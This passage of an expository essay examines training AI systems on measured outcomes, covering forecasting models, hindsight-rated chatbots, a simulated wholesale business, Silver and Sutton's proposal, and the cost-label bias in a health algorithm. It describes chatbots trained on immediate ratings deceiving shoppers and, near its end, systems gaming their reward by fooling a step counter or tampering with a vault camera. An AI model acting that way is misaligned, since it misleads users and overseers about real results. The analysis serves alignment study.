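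Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this for questions with several possible answers, where the distortion can also make a model too cautious. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the average but did not divide by the standard deviation.

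### Results of the training

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 further questions made in the same way and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. These are the Brier scores, for which lower is better:

| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
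|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. Asking the original model seven times and taking the median helped little, so the improvement did not come only from smoothing out random variation.

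Part of the improvement may come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen. Metaculus reports that about 70% of the questions on its main site resolve to "no". If the test questions followed that pattern, answering 30% every time would score 0.21, about as well as the larger model did. To reach 0.179, the trained model would also have had to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

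Some test events may also have been in Qwen3's original training data. Turtel and colleagues say that all the training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff date and treated its release in April 2025 as the latest possible one. The Qwen3 models that hadn't been trained on outcomes may have had the same advantage, so this doesn't easily explain the difference between them and the smaller, trained model, although training on outcomes could have made that model better at using information from its original training.

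All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of training data, so they have an interest in showing that the method works. They have published the model and its training data, so others can check the result.

### Other forecasters trained on outcomes

The company's researchers had already reported a similar result with colleagues at Stanford and the London School of Economics. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to match or exceed the accuracy of leading models of the time. Other groups have since obtained gains with different models and questions.

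Chandak and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news. They used open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, rather than yes-or-no ones. A model with faulty reasoning has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, but it is unlikely to guess a name. On questions from May to August 2025, after the base model's release, their model was competitive with much larger commercial ones. Its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

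Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, had a model search for its own evidence and make forecasts on several dates before each event. This let them score several forecasts, each based on different information, against one outcome. They trained the model on 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. On later events, the share of questions where the answer the model rated most likely was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores are higher than those above because many questions had several possible answers and the errors for all of them count. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have given a score of 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

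Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The increase means the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 69%, up from about 65%. Without Mantic's research summaries and tools, the gain was three points instead of seven. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the log score puts no limit on the penalty for a single very bad forecast.

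Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. By training on later questions, the model could have learned about events that decided some of the test questions. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk by training only on questions with earlier forecast dates than their test questions.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model to search the web before answering questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. It had the best Brier score of the models they tested, 0.254 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.256, and the small model cost about 5% as much. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than any of them. The questions were hard because the researchers left out those on which the betting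 market was nearly certain. The market price, which they hid from the models, scored 0.189. Training most clearly improved the model's calibration and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%.

### Comparison with skilled people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions of this kind. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability) for the outcome that occurred, averaged over all the questions. The score was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference that chance could easily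 explain. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment uses human forecasters in its client work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

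Some of the questions come with a market price, which a system can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on the institute's benchmark did worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none clearly beat it, including the superforecasters, so the price is a demanding standard.

These comparisons show how well AI can forecast but not how much training on outcomes contributes. In the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used general OpenAI models. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in another Metaculus contest in autumn 2025, before the company had trained a model specifically for forecasting.

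### Problems with the labels

#### Leaked information

To keep later information out of the evidence, Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of news sites and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the answer was due. They avoided search engines because websites update old articles and the order of search results can reflect later events.

The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues wrote each question from the article that reported the outcome, and even after a first round of checks, over 40% of the questions leaked it. Training on questions with the leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to rely on clues that real questions don't contain. Subtler hints are harder to remove. One of their sample questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which implies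 that someone will be. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk by writing their questions only from articles published before the forecast date.

Filters can also remove too much. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed anything dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result. In one test, their trained model had to forecast on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages, and the model's notes were about what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. The model gave a 20% chance of a meeting. None took place, so its Brier score was 0.04, where 0 is perfect. In training, the same answer would have earned 0.96 out of 1, even though it was based on a situation two years out of date.

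#### Questions chosen because they have answers

Every question in the training data has an outcome because the developers removed those without one. Chandak and colleagues' checks rejected 60% of their generated questions, most often because the source article didn't clearly settle the answer. Even questions that people write carefully can fail. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament.

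These are selective labels, so a model may learn to predict who wins an election but get little practice at predicting whether a ceasefire will hold, if the two sides dispute what counts as breaking it. Its test score won't show this weakness if the test leaves out the same kinds of questions. Chandak and colleagues still had good reason to filter strictly, since *Curating the Future*, a later version of their paper, reports that training directly on the unfiltered questions made the model worse.

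#### Mistakes by the resolver

Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise but cannot reward the model for misleading the resolver. Even random noise can matter when events are rare. If a resolver gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, an event with a 70% chance will be labeled "yes" 68% of the time, which makes little difference. An event with a 2% chance will be labeled "yes" 6.8% of the time, and almost three-quarters of those labels will be false. The log score would then reward the model for forecasting 6.8% rather than 2%.

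Real mistakes may also follow a pattern. If only local newspapers report an event, the resolver may miss the reports and record that the event didn't happen. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their automated process may have biases and gaps in coverage.

When the answer is a name instead of yes or no, a language model usually has to decide whether answers such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" match. Chandak and colleagues used one model for this in training and another in testing. The two agreed about 97% of the time, and manual checks found them accurate in at least 95% of cases. These figures measure only how well the models match names, which is easier than finding out what happened.

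#### Short horizons

Turtel and colleagues' forecasts were for a few days to several weeks ahead, and Afifi and colleagues' were for 7 to 90 days ahead.

Training a model to make longer forecasts is difficult because each outcome must become known after the model's knowledge cutoff but before training begins. If the cutoff is nine months before training, developers can't train the model on year-ahead forecasts that start after the cutoff. They could use an older model, but it would usually be less capable. Some old questions also become useless with each new model because its pretraining data already contains the answers.

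Before outcomes are known, researchers can check whether long-range forecasts are consistent with each other, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. *OpenForecaster* reports that on questions about 2025 to 2028, training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 15% overall. But the model became 46% worse on a check that compares the chance it gives an event with the chance it gives the opposite.

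### Why forecasting avoids most of the problems in medicine

A forecast about a past election can't affect the outcome, unlike a hospital's prediction about a patient, which can change how the patient is treated. Developers know the answer to every question they keep, whatever the model forecasts, so a low forecast doesn't remove a case from the data, whereas a lender's refusal does. If the model gives an event a 5% chance and the event happens, the model receives a poor score and learns from it.

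Forecasters also usually want to know what will happen given everything people are likely to do. The recorded outcome is the right label for that question, much as the deaths of asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data were the right labels for an insurer.

The problems return when someone uses the forecast to choose an action. A model trained on past banking crises would learn how often troubled banks fail in a world where governments rescue many of them. It might correctly give a bank a 10% chance of failure because a rescue is likely. A finance minister who took the low figure as a reason not to rescue the bank would make the same mistake as a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home. To advise the minister, the model would need to estimate the chance of failure without a rescue, and the records of rescued banks don't show what would have happened without one.

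### Ratings given after simulated consequences

There is often no record of how things turned out for people who followed a chatbot's advice, so Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes instead. Besides the shopping task, they tested chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses. In all three tasks, the chatbot could see the details of three options, and the user had to ask it about them.

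The language model Llama 3.1 70B played both the user and the rater. As the rater, it chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or after seeing the simulated consequences of the user's choice. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. With restaurants and courses, as with shopping, training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied at first but made their choices worse. Training on hindsight ratings improved their choices.

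In the human study, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. The researchers gave them a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After making their choice, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

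| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The other differences were large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, this was an experiment in which the researchers set the participants' requirements and the chatbots had produced their answers in advance. People who didn't buy anything received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable purchase had no reason to lower their rating.

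Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to discourage deception. It doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by making false promises. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, but the simulation provides no new evidence about the world, so it can't reveal a harm that nobody has discovered. The researchers' table already listed whether a television had 8K resolution. If someone had simulated the effects of fialuridine in early 1993 using what doctors then knew, the simulated patients would probably have recovered. If a simulation wrongly favours certain products, training can also teach the chatbot to recommend them.

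The researchers themselves note that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

### Running a simulated business

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), from the company Oro AI, study consequences of this kind in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. They built SMB Bench, a simulation in which a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning the model reads the sales records and its own notes, then places orders.

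Some of the model's mistakes take weeks to show. If a product runs out, the sales records don't include the customers who would have bought it. Restaurants that receive less than they ordered gradually order less. The model can protect restaurants from shortages by having the business make emergency purchases, but these cost about two and a half times the wholesale price and use up cash.

The researchers ran 16 leading models a total of 859 times. Only three earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 over the 90 days. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted expert strategy using the same information made $10,795.

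In many cases, the models described a problem in their notes but did not act on it. A closer study of nine models found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a demand forecast. In 107 of them, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Restaurants could cut their orders in 323 of the runs. In 69 of these, the model wrote that its own failed deliveries were causing the fall in orders, but it also protected all the restaurants within three days in only 12. The researchers could replay the simulation from any morning. When they added the extra orders that the models' notes called for, profits rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

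#### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They had earlier trained a related model to copy the actions of successful runs, but this did not work. When that model took over a business on day 60, it broke down before the end in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run.

For the new training, they restored a business to a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run and had the model continue from there four times. Each continuation faced the same chance events. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

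The researchers tested the model before and after training on a business it had not seen, with the same instructions and 12 runs each:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times it withdrew protection from customers, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide lost sales | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

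The model recognised the problem about as often as before training but kept to its response more consistently. A single bad run, in which the untrained model withdrew protection 31 times in two days, probably accounts for much of the difference in consistency. Too few runs had large losses to show a reliable change. Profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could also be due to chance.

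The trained model still lost money, partly because it kept too little stock and made emergency purchases to protect customers. These purchases cost $11,868 per run, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of that spending came when the model had left cheaper wholesale offers unused. The model had practised only from day 60 onwards, with at most 30 days of consequences, so it had no experience in training of how early orders would affect the end of the period. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting some practice runs as early as day 12.

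## Whether an outcome frees the label from human judgment

In the simulated wholesale business, the profit at the end of the run determined whether an order was wise, so nobody had to judge it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI systems should learn mainly in this way, from the consequences of their own actions, in the real world as well as in simulations. David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who helped to pioneer the field, have each since founded a company to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,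 and How to Start It Again*.

### The case against judging in advance

Silver and Sutton contrast two kinds of reward. In what they call human prejudgement, an expert decides whether a system's proposal is good before anyone has tried it. A grounded reward comes from the environment after the system has acted.

They object that prejudgement limits how well a system can perform. Suppose one treatment plan would cure 80% of patients and another would cure 60%, but experts prefer the second because the first relies on a mechanism they don't know about. Training on the experts' ratings teaches the system to recommend the second plan, and further training only makes it do so more reliably. Training on the number of cures would teach it to recommend the first.

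A system trained on human ratings is limited by what its raters can appreciate, which may exceed what they can do themselves. Someone who could never write a good song can often recognise one, so the system can still surpass its raters. But it can't learn to prefer a plan that they consistently undervalue. The strongest claim for measured outcomes is that they remove this limit, because a treatment that cures patients is labelled a success whether or not any expert understands it.

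Silver and Sutton's main evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, discovered strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. These successes show that a system with a reliable reward can go beyond human examples. However, both systems could check their results immediately and try again as many times as needed, which is rarely possible with delayed outcomes.

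They also imagine systems trained to match the answers of past experts. One trained on answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that learned only from the experts' approval could not have done.

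#### Their examples

Silver and Sutton suggest measurements for several everyday and scientific goals:

| Goal | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Better health | Resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels |
| Learning Spanish | Exam results |
| Less global warming | Measured carbon dioxide levels |
| A stronger material | Strength and stiffness in a materials simulator |
| A better cake | Whether the person who ate it found it tasty |

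The cake example shows that the proposal keeps people in the process. A person's report can be a grounded reward if it describes a consequence, and someone who has eaten the cake is a better authority on its taste than a chef who has only read the recipe. The materials example is weaker because a simulator only gives a prediction, and a material that is strong in the simulator may still crack when someone makes it.

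#### What users would do

A system that maximised one fixed measurement would be hard to direct towards what different people want. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that computes a single reward from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes how the network chooses and combines the measurements.

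The system learns to improve the measured results, and the user's feedback adjusts which measurements count. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning, and that people could correct a bad reward before it did serious damage. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the system's goals will match what people want.

### Six premises

Silver and Sutton don't present their argument as a list of premises, but for outcomes to avoid the weaknesses of human judgment, all of the following need to be true:

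1. The outcome does not depend on the judge's ability.
2. People can recognise the outcome and credit it to the right cause.
3. The record measures what matters.
4. The record stays accurate when developers optimise a system for it.
5. People can afford the system's mistakes while it learns.
6. Lessons from cases with outcomes carry over to cases without them.

Silver accepts a limit on the fifth premise. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that Silver told a conference panel that this kind of learning belongs in areas where mistakes are small. Premises 4 to 6 concern what happens during and after training. Premises 1 to 3 concern the label itself, and if any of them is false, human judgment has affected the label before training begins.

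### Outcomes can prove every expert wrong

If a panel of engineers unanimously declares a bridge safe and it collapses under ordinary traffic, the panel was wrong. Nobody needs to be a better engineer than the panelists to see this. Likewise, a patient's death refutes a unanimous prediction that the patient would live.

Outcomes have overturned expert opinion, as when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that drugs doctors trusted to prevent deaths were causing them. Experts can also misjudge their own projects. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022) asked lead investigators of clinical trials how likely their own trials were to succeed, recruit enough patients and finish on time. The 740 who replied tended to be too optimistic, though they were only about one in six of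 those invited and may not be typical. The researchers could check every forecast against a result without knowing more about the trials than the people running them.

Persuasion doesn't help either. A well-written report may win over a panel of engineers, but it won't hold up the bridge.

This independence has limits. An outcome can refute a confident prediction, but a panel that gave the bridge a 1% chance of collapse may have been right even if the bridge collapses. The outcome also isn't independent of the judge's opinion if that opinion determines what happens next, as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover. But where the judge can't influence the result, premise 1 is true, and it is the best reason for training on outcomes.

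### Recognising an event and finding its cause

Anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed, but it takes an investigation to find out whether the design, the steel, the maintenance or an overloaded lorry caused it. The collapse is a label for the bridge, but it becomes a label for the design only when someone judges that the design was the cause.

Recognising an event and identifying its cause can both be difficult. The early stages of liver failure are harder to recognise than a death. But even an obvious event can produce the wrong label, as when the fialuridine investigators knew that patients had died but attributed the deaths to other causes.

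Doctors usually have to judge the cause of a liver injury case by case. *A new framework for advancing in drug-induced liver injury research* (2022) describes how a European registry does this. Each month, a panel reviews all the evidence and sometimes asks for more. The panel has at least three experienced clinicians, all from outside the hospital that enrolled the patient. They also use a standard scale to score how likely it is that a drug caused the injury. If the score differs from their judgment, the registry goes with their judgment.

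These clinicians know when the injury began and what the tests found, but their label is still an opinion formed later, and a model trained on it will learn any mistakes they share. Human judgment then limits the model again, which is what Silver and Sutton object to, although the limit may be higher than before.

#### Comparing groups instead of judging cases

A randomised trial can estimate how many cases of liver failure a drug causes without anyone having to judge what caused a particular patient's illness. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people who take the drug develop liver failure, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar people who take a placebo. If the difference isn't due to chance, the drug caused about 20 extra cases.

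But the trial doesn't show which 20 of the 30 patients the drug harmed. It labels the drug at that dose, so a model that predicts the toxicity of molecules could learn from it. Training a model to predict which patients are vulnerable would require a much larger trial or an expert's opinion about each injury.

#### When a system takes many actions

Tracing an outcome to its cause becomes harder when a system acts continuously. A health assistant might make 50 suggestions over three months, after which the user's resting heart rate falls. The cause could be one suggestion, several of them together, or a new job with a longer walk to work. Silver and Sutton point out that a useful step may bring no immediate benefit or even make things worse for a while, so the assistant can't simply credit its most recent advice.

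Their answer is a world model, which predicts how each action will change what happens next. It might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would respond to a recommendation for a local gym or for a health podcast. The system compares its predictions with what follows and corrects its errors. This can work if the system has tried different actions in similar situations. But if it suggests the gym only to people who already seem keen to exercise, its predictions are subject to the same confounding by treatment as conclusions from any other observational data.

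Carbon dioxide is an even harder case. Instruments can measure its level in the atmosphere precisely, but that level reflects activity across the whole world. If an AI system helps one steelworks cut its emissions, the effect on the global level will be too small to detect. The system's developers would have to reward it for a result closer to its own actions, such as lower emissions at the steelworks, and someone would have to check that production hadn't moved elsewhere.

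### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A record can be accurate, complete and free of anyone's opinion but still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

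The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. Those later costs are a delayed outcome label. Insurers record them carefully, and no expert has to assess how ill anyone is. Costs also seem a reasonable guide to need, because sicker people generally receive more care.

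#### The gap at equal scores

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score.

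The algorithm worked well when judged by costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

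This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an average of $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even when insured. Black patients may trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently. The algorithm predicted the resulting costs correctly, so it gave lower priority for extra care to patients who received less care than they needed.

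#### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. They tested each on patients held back from training and examined the 3% with the highest predicted risk:

| Outcome used as the label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
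| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The paper's larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill.

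Doctors' judgment did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

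#### No label settles what matters

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The programme was meant to help patients, and the sickest patients are not always the ones it would help most, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they are. In the notation of potential outcomes, the hospital wants to know the difference between *Y*(programme) and *Y*(no programme), and neither costs nor diagnoses measure it.

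*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method that uses data to compare three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions), and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one. But someone had to propose those labels and decide what would count as bias. A health system that aimed only to control spending could reasonably have kept total costs as its label.

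The same issue affects Silver and Sutton's examples. A Spanish exam measures what its writers chose to test. Someone learning Spanish to talk to their grandmother in Bogotá may pass the exam and still be unable to understand her on the phone.

### Good decisions that end badly

Even when the record measures what matters, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Consider a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition and a life expectancy of 65. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If he has it and dies, the decision may still have been a good one, because he chose a 92% chance of about 15 years without pain over about ten years with it.

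Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, used this case to test whether people can separate the quality of a decision from its result. They asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The average rating for a doctor who chose the bypass was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died.

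Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but as a group those seven had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. Four students believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had been influenced by them.

In another experiment, the decisions were bets on a fair roulette wheel, so the decision-maker could not have had hidden information. Participants still rated a bet more highly if it won. They even gave a lower rating to someone who took a guaranteed $200 if the bet that person turned down would have won.

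One experiment used two decks of cards, one with equal numbers of red and black cards and the other with an unknown mixture. Participants imagined another student choosing a deck for both of them, and each would win $20 if the next card was red. In one version, the student chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones, but not after a red card. Participants still trusted the student more after two wins than after two losses. Of the 29 who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

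Some of these experiments were small, but a much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), confirmed the main finding. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, a bigger effect than in the original experiment. Among those who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

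Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that when an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, which is why it makes sense to investigate a space shuttle accident. An evaluator can also learn about the odds from a result, as with the first card from the unknown deck. But when the odds are already known, it is a mistake to treat the result as further evidence about the decision.

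People who rate an AI system's advice after seeing its consequences are likely to show the same bias. They are harder to mislead with false promises, but they may rate sound advice poorly because bad luck followed it.

### How many outcomes are enough

Training on outcomes also rewards lucky decisions and penalises unlucky ones. Its defence is that luck tends to cancel out over many cases. Suppose a careful doctor recommends operations that kill 8% of patients, while a careless doctor recommends operations that kill 16% of similar patients. An evaluator sees only one doctor's results, and initially thinks each doctor equally likely. After one death, the evaluator should be 67% confident that this is the careless doctor, and after one survival, 48% confident. More cases make the answer clearer:

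| Operations observed | Expected deaths, careful doctor | Expected deaths, careless doctor | Chance of identifying the wrong doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 46% |
| 25 | 2 | 4 | 27% |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | About 10% |
| 400 | 32 | 64 | Less than 1% |

The random error in an average generally shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Averaging reduces only random error. The health-cost algorithm's bias came from the choice of label, so it remained even in the records of 3.7 million patients.

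Many decisions don't come in hundreds of similar cases. Suppose a new way of teaching Spanish raises exam scores by three points, while individual scores vary with a standard deviation of ten points for other reasons. Detecting the improvement with 80% probability would take about 175 students for each method. A personal tutor that learned from only one student would need about 350 exam results, which would take about 175 years at two exams a year.

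The tutor could learn from thousands of students at once, but its developers would then have to decide which students are similar enough to count as repetitions of the same case. A method that works for teenagers may not suit a retired engineer, and averaging over too broad a group may hide that difference. If the groups are too narrow, each will have so few students that the results will mostly reflect luck.

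Many outcomes can also contain less evidence than they seem to. If a bank makes 10,000 loans shortly before a recession, many may default for the same reason. The bank has 10,000 labels but only one example of how its lending policy performs in a recession.

For rare or unique decisions, such as whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, there may never be enough outcomes. Baron and Hershey suggest taking the decision maker's position when re-examining decisions that turned out badly, and using only what was known at the time. This removes luck from the evaluation but requires an evaluator who can tell a good decision from a bad one. People wanted outcome labels because such evaluators are sometimes unavailable.

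### The judgments that remain

If someone asks an AI assistant to improve their fitness, later measurements can replace human ratings of its exercise plans, but people still have to make several decisions, starting with which outcome to use. Resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps can move in different directions. For example, a new parent may walk more and sleep less. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each measure counts.

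Somebody also has to decide when to measure the outcome. A hard training programme may make the user tired in the first week, fitter after three months and injured after a year. The same programme can receive three different labels, and the latest isn't necessarily the best, because more unrelated events will have affected the user by then.

The result also needs a comparison. A 70-year-old whose fitness stays the same for five years hasn't improved, but has probably done well compared with other people of that age. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the assistant. To estimate that, developers can look for similar people who didn't use it, but they have to decide what counts as similar.

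If a user's knee starts to hurt after an assistant recommends exercises, somebody has to decide whether the exercises caused the pain. If the developers attribute it to age, the assistant will keep recommending the same exercises to other people.

Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves many of these choices to a neural network that learns from users' feedback. But users can correct only the faults they notice. If a user is pleased with their progress but doesn't know the programme is wearing out their knee, their feedback will confirm the wrong reward.

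Outcomes still reduce how much people have to understand. A user who can't tell a good exercise plan from a bad one can say they want to climb the stairs without stopping for breath, and the system can then find a plan that no trainer would have recommended. The system is no longer limited to plans that raters would approve, but people still determine which results it counts as success and which harms it can learn to avoid. They make these choices once for many cases, which saves effort but also spreads any mistake to all of them. Other raters may correct a rater who misjudges one answer, but the decision to predict cost affected the score of every patient the algorithm assessed.

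## What happens when a system is optimised for measured outcomes

The hospital algorithm predicted medical costs but could not change anyone's bills. Silver and Sutton want systems that act in the world, and such a system could earn more reward either by producing the result people want or by changing the measurement. For example, a fitness assistant rewarded for step counts gains as much when the user straps the step counter to a dog as when the user goes for a walk. A record that measured the right thing before training may therefore stop measuring it once a system learns to improve the record.

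### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It protects a diamond with so many sensors and machines that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted pictures look good, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to a good picture.

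Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them only by the camera's picture. The picture shows a diamond on the pedestal when a plan stops the thief, but also when it lets the thief leave a fake or when it tampers with the camera.

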